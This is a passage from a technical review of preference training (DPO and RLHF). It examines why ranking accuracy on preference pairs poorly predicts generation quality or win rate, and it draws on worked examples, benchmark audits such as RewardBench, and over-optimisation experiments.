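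Chen and colleagues see a wrong likelihood order as a flaw in both DPO and RLHF. But the optimum leaves some pairs uncorrected because the developer chose to keep the model close to the reference, and a smaller $\beta$ would let the model move further from it. The likelihood of a single response is also a poor guide to the kind of answer a model tends to write. A detailed answer can be worded in far more ways than a curt one, so a model can write detailed answers most of the time even though any particular detailed answer is far less probable than a particular curt reply.

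### Where the remaining probability goes

Correcting the likelihood order would still not guarantee good text, because a preference pair constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of its two responses, and the rest of the distribution can change freely.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, in falling order of quality. In every training pair, A is preferred to B, and $\beta$ is 1. The reference model gives the responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the trained model gives them 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75. Training has halved A's probability and divided B's by eight, so the reward margin is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The implicit reward and the likelihood both rank A above B, ranking accuracy is 100%, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.223. Yet the trained model generates C, the worst response, 75% of the time. If a judge always picks the better response and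 splits ties evenly, the model's win rate against the reference model falls from 50% to 25.5%.

The trained model even satisfies the formula for the exact optimum. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, A should be four times as probable as B, and it is. Any other model with the same ratio has the same loss and the same accuracy:

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Loss | Ranking accuracy | Win rate against the reference model |
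|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.223 | 100% | 72.0% |
| 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.223 | 100% | 59.6% |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.223 | 100% | 25.5% |

In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues described this as an under-constrained objective. They represented the data set as a matrix with one row per pair and one column for every possible combination of prompt and response. Each row has +1 in the preferred response's column, −1 in the dispreferred response's column, and zeros elsewhere. There are far more columns than rows, so many different changes to the model leave every reward margin unchanged. They proved that, under certain conditions, the loss has infinitely many minima that assign probability to responses outside the data.

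Their smallest example also has three responses, but its two pairs contradict each other, with $y_1$ preferred in one and $y_2$ in the other. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, any model that does the same minimises the DPO loss. One such model splits its probability between the two, and another puts practically all of it on $y_3$, which nobody has rated. The loss has a finite minimum because the pairs contradict each other. Without the contradiction, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, and the probability of $y_3$ would still be undetermined.

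To see whether training drifts in this way, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose one of three actions at each step of a tree. They first fine-tuned it on a preferred sequence and then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single pair of sequences. With all three methods, both sequences became less probable, and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

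Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. One of their theorems states that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response is missing from the pool the pairs are drawn from. Taken literally, this can't be true in general. Probabilities sum to one, so if both responses in a pair become less probable, some other response must become more probable.

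In a simple model with a separate adjustable score for each response, DPO raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. C's probability still changes when the scores are converted into probabilities. Starting from probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for A, B and C, the model reaches a four-to-one A-to-B ratio at about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and its win rate rises to about 62%. Starting from 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the same change in scores raises C's probability to 0.27. In a neural network, responses also share parameters, so an update to one response can change the scores of others, depending partly on the tokens they have in common. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine whether the collapse onto C happens.

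Pan and colleagues' practical point holds despite this objection. If a good response and a bad one are both missing from the data, the DPO loss does not directly favour the good one.

RLHF partly guards against this because its KL penalty applies to everything the language model writes, whereas DPO uses the reference model only on the responses in the pairs. In the table, the divergence from the reference model is 0.15 when C keeps its probability of 0.2 and 0.75 when that probability rises to 0.75. The penalty therefore discourages the second outcome unless the reward model gives C a high score. That can happen, since a reward model trained only on A and B also has no evidence about C and may score it too highly.

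### From ranked pairs to a win rate

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) treat such cases as a general weakness of DPO. They say an objective has win rate-correspondence if every improvement in the objective also improves the win rate. Maximising the win rate directly has this property by definition, but they show that DPO lacks it. In one of their counterexamples, which closely resembles the case above, a model ranks A and B correctly but gives most of its probability to a much worse response that the reference model never writes.

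They also argue that win rate is the only evaluation that follows from preference data alone, up to a choice of how to scale the preference probabilities. The argument rests on two requirements. When two models each always give one fixed response, the model whose response people are more likely to prefer must score higher. When a model is a mixture of two others, its score must be the same mixture of their scores. Ranking accuracy fails the mixture requirement because it gives weight to pairs of responses that the model may almost never write. The mixture requirement is reasonable for someone interested in average quality, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion, and a developer who worries mainly about rare, very harmful answers might reject it.

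A model can have a better DPO loss but a lower win rate than another, even when the loss is computed on fresh data. Zhang and Ranganath compare two models on three responses, with known preference probabilities and with one response in each pair drawn from the model under evaluation. The model with the better loss, 0.59 against 0.64, has a slightly lower win rate and has moved slightly further from the reference model. Ranking accuracy is a better guide than the loss in this example, because the implicit reward of the model with the better loss misranks one of the three pairs, while the other model's implicit reward ranks all three correctly. A result about the DPO loss therefore doesn't automatically apply to ranking accuracy.

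An exact formula shows how the two are related. Let $f(x,y)$ be the chance that response $y$ beats a response drawn from the reference model. The trained model's win rate against the reference model is the average of $f$ over its own responses. This equals the average of $\rho_\theta f$ over the reference model's responses, where $\rho_\theta$ is the probability ratio whose logarithm gives the implicit reward. Under the reference model, $\rho_\theta$ has an average of 1 and $f$ an average of one half, so

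$$\text{win rate} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(\rho_\theta(x,y),\, f(x,y)\big)$$

The covariance can also be written in terms of pairs. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ drawn independently from the reference model,

$$\text{win rate} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(\rho_\theta(x,y)-\rho_\theta(x,y')\big)\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

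Under the Bradley-Terry model, better responses have a higher $f$, so the product inside the brackets is positive when the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly and negative when it ranks it wrongly. If the implicit reward correctly ranks every pair that the reference model could produce, the win rate can't fall below 50%, even if likelihood orders the responses differently. For a different baseline, the covariance gives the change in win rate rather than the distance from 50%.

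Ranking accuracy depends on the signs of these products but not on their sizes. In the three-response case, the correctly ranked pair of A and B adds 2.4 points to the win rate. The pair of A and C subtracts 18.2 points and the pair of B and C another 8.7, which gives the fall of 24.5. The data contained neither pair with C. Testing on pairs sampled from the reference model would have revealed the problem, because that model generates C 20% of the time. If it generated C once in a million responses, a test set of 1,000 pairs would have a 0.2% chance of containing C. Measured accuracy would then almost certainly be 100%, even if training had raised C's probability to 0.75.

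Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing among DPO checkpoints by win rate rather than by loss. Their experiments also give reason not to judge methods by theory alone, because an objective with the right optimum may still be hard to optimise. When they trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on two data sets, RLHF did worse than its theoretical optimum predicted, and replacing the learned reward model with the judge used for evaluation didn't help. Among several objectives based on win rate, how well the optimiser had reduced the training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did.

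### Ranking correct answers without writing them

A model can outperform its reference model and still be useless if the reference model was bad enough. The theorem by Razin and colleagues mentioned earlier covers this case. They call an implicit reward a verifier if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one by at least a margin $\delta$.

The exact optimum of the penalised objective provides an example. Let the reward be $\delta$ for correct answers and zero for incorrect ones, and let $p$ be the total probability of correct answers under the reference model. The optimal model multiplies the probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and then rescales everything to sum to one, so the total probability of a correct answer becomes

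$$\frac{p\,e^{\delta/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\delta/\beta}} \;\leq\; p\,e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is about 22,000. If the reference model is right 20% of the time, the optimal model is right 99.98% of the time, but if the reference model is right once in a trillion attempts, the optimal model is still right only about once in 45 million. In both cases, the optimal model fully optimises the objective and its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

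Razin and colleagues extend this to problems of growing size. They call a model an efficient generator if its chance of writing a correct answer shrinks no faster than an inverse power of the prompt's length, so a manageable number of attempts will normally produce one. If the reference model is not an efficient generator, the trained model can become a verifier with any chosen margin and still not be an efficient generator.

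In their Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, the model ranked routes almost perfectly but never wrote a correct one, which fits this account. The failure occurred in all three training runs, and impossible prompts didn't cause it, since every graph in the data had at least one valid route. The task is artificial and the model is small, so a stronger model might well find some of the routes. That would raise $p$ and therefore the benefit of accurate ranking.

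For ordinary chat, it is useful to know how much the quality of the reference model's answers varies. Zhang and Ranganath studied supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses when both responses in each pair come from the starting model. They proved that, at the optimum, the gain in win rate over the starting model is twice the variance of $f$, averaged over prompts. In the three-response case, the variance is 0.072 and the gain is 14.4 percentage points. If the starting model's answers are all equally good, the gain is zero.

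### Conditions that restore the link

Ranking accuracy is more informative about generated text when the pairs cover what the model might write. In principle, if a chain of comparisons connects every response to every other and the preference probabilities are known, the comparisons determine the ratio between any two responses' probabilities. Since probabilities sum to one, these ratios determine the whole distribution. In the three-response case, adding comparisons between B and C would be enough. A language model has far too many possible responses for this, so developers must rely on the network to generalise from a small sample.

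What the sample contains also limits how good the answers can become. Pan and colleagues derived the distribution that minimises the DPO loss without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. They did assume that preferred and dispreferred responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

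If $\beta$ is 1 and the dispreferred responses come from the reference model, the optimal model reproduces the distribution of preferred responses. A model trained on mediocre preferred answers and worse dispreferred ones could then rank every pair correctly and still write mediocre text. A smaller $\beta$ sharpens the distribution towards responses that are much more common among the preferred responses than the dispreferred ones, but it can't create examples that the data lack.

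Pan and colleagues' experiments support this reading. Improving the preferred responses while holding the dispreferred ones fixed consistently improved the trained model, whereas changing the quality of the dispreferred ones made little difference. Better preferred responses also helped when the quality gap within each pair stayed the same. Since that gap largely determines how easy a pair is to rank, ranking accuracy might not reflect this improvement.

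Closeness to the reference model helps for a different reason. Suppose the implicit reward misranks a share $e$ of the pairs that the reference model would produce, and no response has become more than $M$ times as probable as it was. The pairwise formula then gives

$$\text{win rate} \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,eM$$

With 2% of pairs misranked and $M = 5$, the win rate against the reference model is at least 45%. With $M = 100$, the bound is below zero and therefore uninformative. Accuracy on the reference model's responses thus limits the possible damage only while the trained model stays near the reference. The bound is a worst case, so it doesn't show that quality will fall as the model moves further away. Chen and colleagues suspect that it does, because pushing the reward margin too far may harm the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

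The most direct way to use accurate ranking is to have the model choose among existing answers. In best-of-$n$ selection, for instance, a system collects $n$ candidate responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It then doesn't matter where the ranking model puts the rest of its probability, as long as the model that generates the candidates still writes good ones.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, analyses an idealised version of this use. A "greedy" method uses its current reward estimate without deliberately exploring uncertain responses. Kang measures "temperature-zero regret", the reward lost by choosing the response that the learned reward ranks highest instead of the truly best one. For offline training on $n$ comparisons sampled from the reference model, the expected regret is at most a constant times $e^{-cn}$,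 with $c > 0$. Earlier bounds for recovering the full optimal distribution shrink only in proportion to $1/n$. The learned reward can therefore identify the best response long before the model's probabilities are right. When the optimisation is exact, this also applies to DPO's implicit reward, because DPO and RLHF then fit the same reward.

Kang makes the strong assumptions that the true reward belongs to the class of functions the learner can fit and that, for every prompt, the best response beats all others by a fixed minimum margin. Open-ended text rarely has such a margin, because the best answer usually has paraphrases that are just as good, though choosing a near-equal paraphrase would add little regret. The margin condition is more plausible for a short list of distinct candidates. Kang's simulation used six possible responses and a simple reward formula rather than a language model.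 Over 200 repeated runs with up to 1,000 comparisons each, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret better than one proportional to $1/n$.

Even for selection, pairwise accuracy is an imperfect measure. Six responses form 15 pairs. A reward that ranks the best response last but orders the other five correctly gets 10 pairs right, an accuracy of 67%. A reward that ranks the best response first and orders the rest at random has the same accuracy on average, but only this second reward selects the best response.

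## What released models score

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested how well released language models rank the responses in preference pairs. They compared likelihoods under each model alone, so their results are likelihood ranking accuracies. The same year, Lambert and colleagues scored DPO-trained models by their implicit rewards and reported much higher numbers. The difference comes partly from the scoring formula and partly from the choice of pairs.

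### The likelihood audit

The audit covered 14 models. Ten were reference models, either only pretrained or also fine-tuned on example answers: GPT-2, Pythia at 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Vicuna 1.5, OLMo, Tulu 2, Zephyr, Mistral and Gemma. The other four had also gone through preference training with DPO or RLHF: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Gemma-7B-IT.

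Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each of six data sets. In Anthropic's helpfulness data (HH-RLHF), crowdworkers chose between answers from Anthropic's models. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) consists of pairs of Reddit replies in which the preferred reply was posted later but got more upvotes. StackExchange Preferences also uses upvotes. Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise and UltraFeedback contain answers written by models. AlpacaFarm has votes from four people per pair.

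Each cell below gives the accuracy with length normalisation, then without it.

| Data set | Chance | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Tulu-2-DPO-7B | Zephyr-7B-DPO | Gemma-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | 50% | 52.0 / 46.2 | 51.4 / 46.1 | 50.9 / 46.5 | 52.5 / 46.7 |
| SHP, test | 50% | 43.9 / 23.1 | 45.3 / 23.4 | 42.5 / 23.4 | 44.1 / 24.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, without ties | 50% | 53.4 / 40.2 | 53.4 / 42.1 | 54.3 / 42.1 | 55.6 / 39.1 |
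| Synthetic Instruct | 50% | 94.5 / 75.4 | 94.4 / 77.7 | 95.1 / 79.6 | 56.6 / 76.5 |
| UltraFeedback, exact order of four | 4.2% | 2.5 / 1.2 | 2.7 / 1.6 | 3.5 / 1.8 | 2.7 / 1.4 |
| StackExchange, exact order | varies | 32.1 / 22.1 | 32.5 / 22.1 | 33.0 / 22.3 | 32.6 / 12.8 |

Apart from Synthetic Instruct, every pairwise score in the table is below 60%, and many are below chance. On SHP, always picking the response to which the model assigned the lower probability would be right about 77% of the time, most likely because the preferred replies tend to be longer. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scores 23.9% on the same pairs. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B-Chat both have a raw accuracy of 40.2%. Without normalisation, the measure seems to reflect response length much more than anything a model learned from preferences.

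Length normalisation brings most of the scores up to about chance, but it doesn't separate the models much better. GPT-2 gets 50.2% on AlpacaFarm, 3 points less than Llama-2-7B-Chat. The one large anomaly is on Synthetic Instruct, where Gemma-7B-IT gets 56.6% and the Gemma model without instruction tuning gets 93.1%. A mismatch in prompt format could cause such a drop, though Chen and colleagues give no explanation.

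The audit includes two models, Tulu 2 and Zephyr, both before and after DPO. Across all six data sets, with and without normalisation, DPO changed their likelihood accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, sometimes up and sometimes down. With 1,000 examples per data set, sampling error alone could account for changes of that size. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred responses and again saw no significant rise in accuracy. This didn't surprise them, because such training doesn't show a model how the preferred response compares with the rejected one.

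### The measured gap to the ideal

On AlpacaFarm, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranks 54% of pairs correctly with length normalisation and 42% without. A perfectly optimised model would reach median idealised accuracies of 98% and 99%. Chen and colleagues call the shortfall the alignment gap. Across the four tuned models, it ranges from 19 points (Gemma-7B-IT, with normalisation) to 59 points (Llama-2-7B-Chat, without normalisation).

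These figures depend on $\beta$. Developers often don't disclose its value, so Chen and colleagues calculated the ideal for $\beta$ = 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 and reported the minimum, median and maximum. A larger $\beta$ leaves more of the reference model's errors in place, so the median should be the result for $\beta = 1$. The choice of $\beta$ matters most for Gemma-7B-IT. Its accuracy of 54% is 19 points below the median normalised ideal of 73% and 43 points below the maximum of 97%. The 54% comes from the paper's summary table, whereas the full results give 55.6%.

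The raw medians look too high for $\beta = 1$. Chen and colleagues replaced a unanimous vote with a preference share of 0.999, which shifts the log-probability gap by $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$. A vote of three to one shifts it by only 1.1. Zephyr's supervised starting model ranks about 42% of the pairs correctly, so an ideal of 99% would require nearly all the other pairs to be wrong by less than 6.9. At the 2 units per token of the earlier worked pair, 6.9 equals three or four extra tokens, and full-length answers usually differ in length by more than that.

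At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Chen and colleagues used to train their Llama 2 models, the two shifts would be 69 and 11. A high ideal accuracy is much more plausible at that value, so there is probably a large gap for models trained with a $\beta$ around 0.1, but the figure of 59 points is at best a rough estimate.

The gap may also have more than one cause. The ideal describes a model trained to the optimum on the same pairs it is tested on. Many of the audited models have no documented training data, so it is unclear which of the six data sets, if any, they were trained on. A model that fitted its own preference data perfectly could still score badly on AlpacaFarm because it generalised poorly, or because its developers had collected different preferences.

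### Implicit rewards on RewardBench

A model's overall RewardBench score is a weighted average of four sections (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning) and a group of older preference test sets, called Prior Sets, which counts at half weight. Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which is also in Chen and colleagues' audit, scored 71.7% overall, and its 70-billion-parameter version scored 76.1%. The best DPO-trained model, StableLM 2 12B Chat, scored 77.4%. An explicit reward model had the highest score, 89.0%, but it also differed from the DPO models in base model and training data.

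The overall score combines very different section scores. Tulu-2-DPO-7B got 97.5% on Chat, where many pairs compare a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, and 56.1% on Chat Hard, which includes polished answers to a slightly different question. It got 73.3% on Safety and 71.8% on Reasoning.

On Prior Sets it got 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing. The other DPO-trained models did little better, with most scoring between 41% and 56%, while the leading explicit reward models scored 71–75%. Some explicit reward models had an advantage because they had been trained on the training portions of these data sets, but others, such as the Starling models, had not been and still did well.

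Prior Sets include Anthropic's helpfulness data and SHP, two of the sources in Chen and colleagues' audit. Implicit rewards also do poorly on this kind of data, so leaving out the reference model does not fully explain the audit's low scores. Noisy labels are part of the reason, but the accuracy ceiling on some of these sets is 60–70%, so a score near 50% still leaves room for improvement.

Training data alone can also change the implicit reward's scores considerably. Two versions of Zephyr-7B, alpha and beta, differ only in how the developers filtered UltraFeedback before DPO. Alpha scored higher on Safety (74.3% against 61.0%), but beta scored higher on Chat (95.3% against 91.6%).

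### Scoring without the reference model

Lambert and colleagues also scored 14 DPO-trained models on the same pairs by likelihood alone, without the reference model. All 14 did worse, by 4.5 to 18 points, with a median drop of about 12. Six of the models are shown below. Their averages come from a separate comparison and don't match the leaderboard scores above, so they are best compared only with each other.

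| Model | With reference | Without | Change in Chat | Change in Chat Hard | Change in Safety | Change in Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 76.1 | 61.3 | −12.0 | −20.9 | −32.1 | +5.7 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
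| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 72.2 | 64.1 | +25.1 | −30.7 | −26.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

The losses were largest on Safety and Chat Hard. Reasoning scores rose for 11 of the 14 models and fell little, if at all, for the other three. Most Reasoning pairs contrast correct code with a buggy version that may differ by only one or two tokens. Length hardly matters for these pairs, and a pretrained model may already assign a higher probability to the correct version, so subtracting the reference model's likelihood could remove useful information.

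Using raw likelihood without a reference model, Tulu-2-DPO-7B scored 61.3% on RewardBench and 42.1% on AlpacaFarm. Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench so that chosen responses are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, which removes likelihood's usual disadvantage when chosen responses are longer. We can therefore learn little about a model from its likelihood accuracy without knowing how the pairs were built.

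Using the wrong reference model is worse than using none. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar but different base model, scores fell to roughly the level of guessing. This is probably because the log-ratio then mostly reflects differences between the two models, which can easily outweigh the small changes made by DPO. This is a problem for audits because some developers don't clearly document which reference model they used. For Mixtral and the Qwen chat models, they state only that they trained with DPO.

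### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased and written by real users. In most sections, a model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

The published results cover explicit reward models and language models prompted to act as judges, but no implicit rewards of DPO-trained models. "Tulu 8B DPO" appears only as the starting point for explicit reward models that Malik and colleagues trained by adding a scoring layer. The best of these scored 68.7%, almost the same as the 68.2% for a reward model built on the supervised version of Tulu.

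The older scores can't be converted either. An implicit reward that ranks the correct answer above each of three wrong answers 72% of the time could rank it above all three anywhere from 16% to 72% of the time, depending on whether its errors fall on the same prompts. The RewardBench figures for DPO-trained models therefore still date from 2024 and cover models that are now several generations old.

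### What a comparison of released models can show

Scores like these describe how a particular model orders particular pairs of responses. They are weak evidence about instruction-following, because the audited models differ in size, pretraining, data and method. Chen and colleagues didn't measure win rates for the released models, so their audit doesn't directly test whether models with higher ranking accuracy follow instructions better.

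The released models include pairs that clearly differ in ability. Llama 2 7B is a pretrained model that continues text, and Llama-2-7B-Chat is a version that Meta trained to answer requests. On AlpacaFarm, the pretrained model has a normalised accuracy of 53.0% and the chat model 53.4%. The chat model's raw accuracy is lower, at 40.2% against 42.1%. Likelihood ranking accuracy barely reflects what the chat model gained from its training. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model follows instructions poorly, and Chen and colleagues don't advocate using the measure to judge model quality.

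Implicit-reward accuracy can also be misleading. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored only 53.6% on RewardBench's easy Chat pairs, but its score rose by 36 points when Lambert and colleagues left out the reference model. The low score is therefore unlikely to mean that the model can hardly tell a good chat answer from a bad one. Lambert and colleagues suspect poor generalisation to unfamiliar data, and an incorrect guess about the undocumented reference model might also have lowered the score.

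Most of the test responses come from other models or from people on internet forums, and a chat model might never write anything like them. How it ranks two Reddit replies is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank its own answers.

Work on explicit reward models suggests caution is also needed when ranking the better models against each other. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues used 17 explicit reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model with PPO. Nine shared the Tulu model's origins and training prompts, and scored between about 50% and 69% on RewardBench 2. Training with each of the nine raised the average on a set of downstream tasks from 54.1 to around 60. Three others, built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, scored 69–73%, but training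 with them raised the average to only 54.5–56.4.

When the task was instead to select the best of 16 existing answers, benchmark accuracy correlated strongly with performance (0.87 across 113 reward models). DPO differs because the same network both ranks and writes answers, but these results make it risky to assume that the more accurate of two unrelated models will also write better answers.

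## Training runs that track accuracy and win rate together

Researchers can isolate the role of ranking accuracy better within a training run than by comparing released models, which differ in too many other ways. The starting model and data stay the same, and researchers can measure accuracy and win rate at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) or repeat the run with one setting changed.

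### How few rankings DPO corrects

In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds for each. All three models had supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO for five epochs for GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B and one for Llama 2. To see which rankings changed, they sorted 1,000 training pairs into four groups, according to whether the reference model's likelihoods ranked each pair correctly and whether the current model's did.

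In the Pythia run described in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but mostly because the reward margin widened on pairs that were already in the right order. By the time validation loss reached its lowest point, where developers would normally stop training, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ordered wrongly. Likelihood ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

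Likelihood accuracy can therefore rise only slightly during training. In the audit of released models, Pythia-2.8B ordered 46.6% of the HH-RLHF training pairs correctly. If the fine-tuned reference model did about as well, correcting fewer than 10% of the remaining pairs would add at most about 5 percentage points, and any pairs that training pushed into the wrong order would reduce that gain.

The reason, as explained earlier, is that closing a large gap in the reference model requires an extremely low loss. One of the hardest pairs follows a conversation about VPN services. The preferred response is a long paragraph of advice, the dispreferred one is "You're welcome", and the reference model assigned the short reply a log-probability 458 higher. After training, the average loss on this pair was 3.05, equivalent to a reward margin of about −3, so even the implicit reward ranked the pair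 incorrectly. The label is also debatable, since the long answer recommends a specific VPN after stating that it can't.

### A link that reverses

Chen and colleagues measured the likelihood ranking accuracy and win rate of Pythia-2.8B throughout its first epoch of training. For the win rate, they sampled 500 responses to training prompts and had AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge compare them with the reference model's. They plotted both measures against how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values.

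Accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later win rate fell while accuracy kept rising. The test loss was still falling then, so this was not ordinary overfitting, and a developer monitoring that loss would have seen no sign of the decline. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the measurements on the test set.

The win rates come from one model size and one data set, and a win rate based on 500 responses has a standard error of about 2 points. Accuracy also changed only modestly. The curves support a change in the direction of the link between accuracy and win rate, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how strong the link was on either side of that change.

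### Varying the reference model's influence

To test whether the reference model was responsible, Chen and colleagues added a constant $\gamma$ to the DPO loss that scales the reference model's contribution:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \gamma\,\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\big]$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the preferred response's log-probability minus the dispreferred one's under the trained model, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. At $\gamma = 0$ the reference model drops out, and the loss on a pair is below 0.693 exactly when the trained model's likelihood orders it correctly. The effect is easiest to see on the worked pair from earlier, in which the reference model favours the dispreferred response by 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1:

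| $\gamma$ | Value inside $\sigma$ at the start | Weight in the gradient at the start | Loss at which the likelihood order becomes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.018 |

For a pair that the reference model already orders correctly by a margin of 20, the starting weight instead rises from 0.12 at $\gamma = 0$ to 0.88 at $\gamma = 2$. Raising $\gamma$ therefore shifts the focus of training from the reference model's mistakes to pairs it already orders correctly.

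Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with nine values of $\gamma$, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. Accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction from model to model only among the four models with $\gamma$ of 1.25 or more, which don't include ordinary DPO. All nine used hyperparameters tuned for ordinary DPO, which may have put the other eight at a disadvantage. Changing $\gamma$ alters both how far the weights move and which pairs get the most training, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

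### The hump in win rate

Rafailov and colleagues covered far more settings in their 2024 study of over-optimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs from the TL;DR data set. They applied DPO, IPO and SLiC to each model size at seven values of $\beta$, giving 63 combinations. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries written by people. The standard error of a win rate on that many posts is about 3 percentage points.

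For all three methods, win rate rose and then fell as the model's KL divergence from the reference model increased. The runs with the weakest penalty were best after about a quarter of an epoch (roughly 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates), and further training made them worse while their KL divergence kept growing. The learning rate reached its full value only at update 150. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated only a few checkpoints per epoch, so the true peak may have come somewhat earlier or later.

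To describe the hump, they borrowed a formula from earlier work on RLHF. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $R$ stands for quality and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump without singling out this formula.

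The smallest model moved furthest from its reference under the same settings and began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO over-optimised less than DPO or SLiC, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO did so little or not at all. Rafailov and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with DPO and SLiC. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) used TL;DR again, trained for two epochs, and judged the outputs with a separate reward model. At $\beta = 0.01$, models trained with all but one of the earlier remedies it tested still over-optimised.

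### Implicit-reward accuracy against win rate

Rafailov and colleagues plotted each model's implicit-reward accuracy against its win rate. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both classified pairs more accurately and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, accuracy did not predict win rate. Training loss was no better a predictor of win rate than accuracy.

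Accuracy and win rate can be related even when their correlation is near zero. Suppose five checkpoints have accuracies of 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68% and win rates of 40, 48, 50, 48 and 40%. Win rate rises with accuracy over the first three checkpoints, then falls symmetrically as accuracy keeps rising, so the correlation is exactly zero. Pooling runs with different values of $\beta$ would make this pattern harder to see, because their win rates would peak at different accuracies. Something like this may have happened in the TL;DR experiments, although the published results don't establish it.

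He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF. As the model's KL divergence from the reference increased, DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then declined. They treat this accuracy as a measure of the implicit reward's quality, so the result extends the reversal that Chen and colleagues saw with likelihood rankings to implicit reward rankings, and to a newer and larger model.

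### What distance from the reference model explains

The two 2024 studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy by likelihood, while Rafailov and colleagues measured it by implicit reward, so neither finding could directly refute the other. Chen and colleagues also followed a run from its beginning, which makes a change of direction easier to see, whereas Rafailov and colleagues pooled checkpoints and settings from both sides of the peak. Zhang and Ranganath attribute both results to the same cause, that a better DPO loss need not mean a better win rate.

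The covariance formula for win rate suggests why distance should matter. It links the probability ratio $\rho_\theta$ to response quality $f$. Since $\rho_\theta = \exp(\hat r_\theta/\beta)$, a model that has barely moved has $\rho_\theta \approx 1 + \hat r_\theta/\beta$, so

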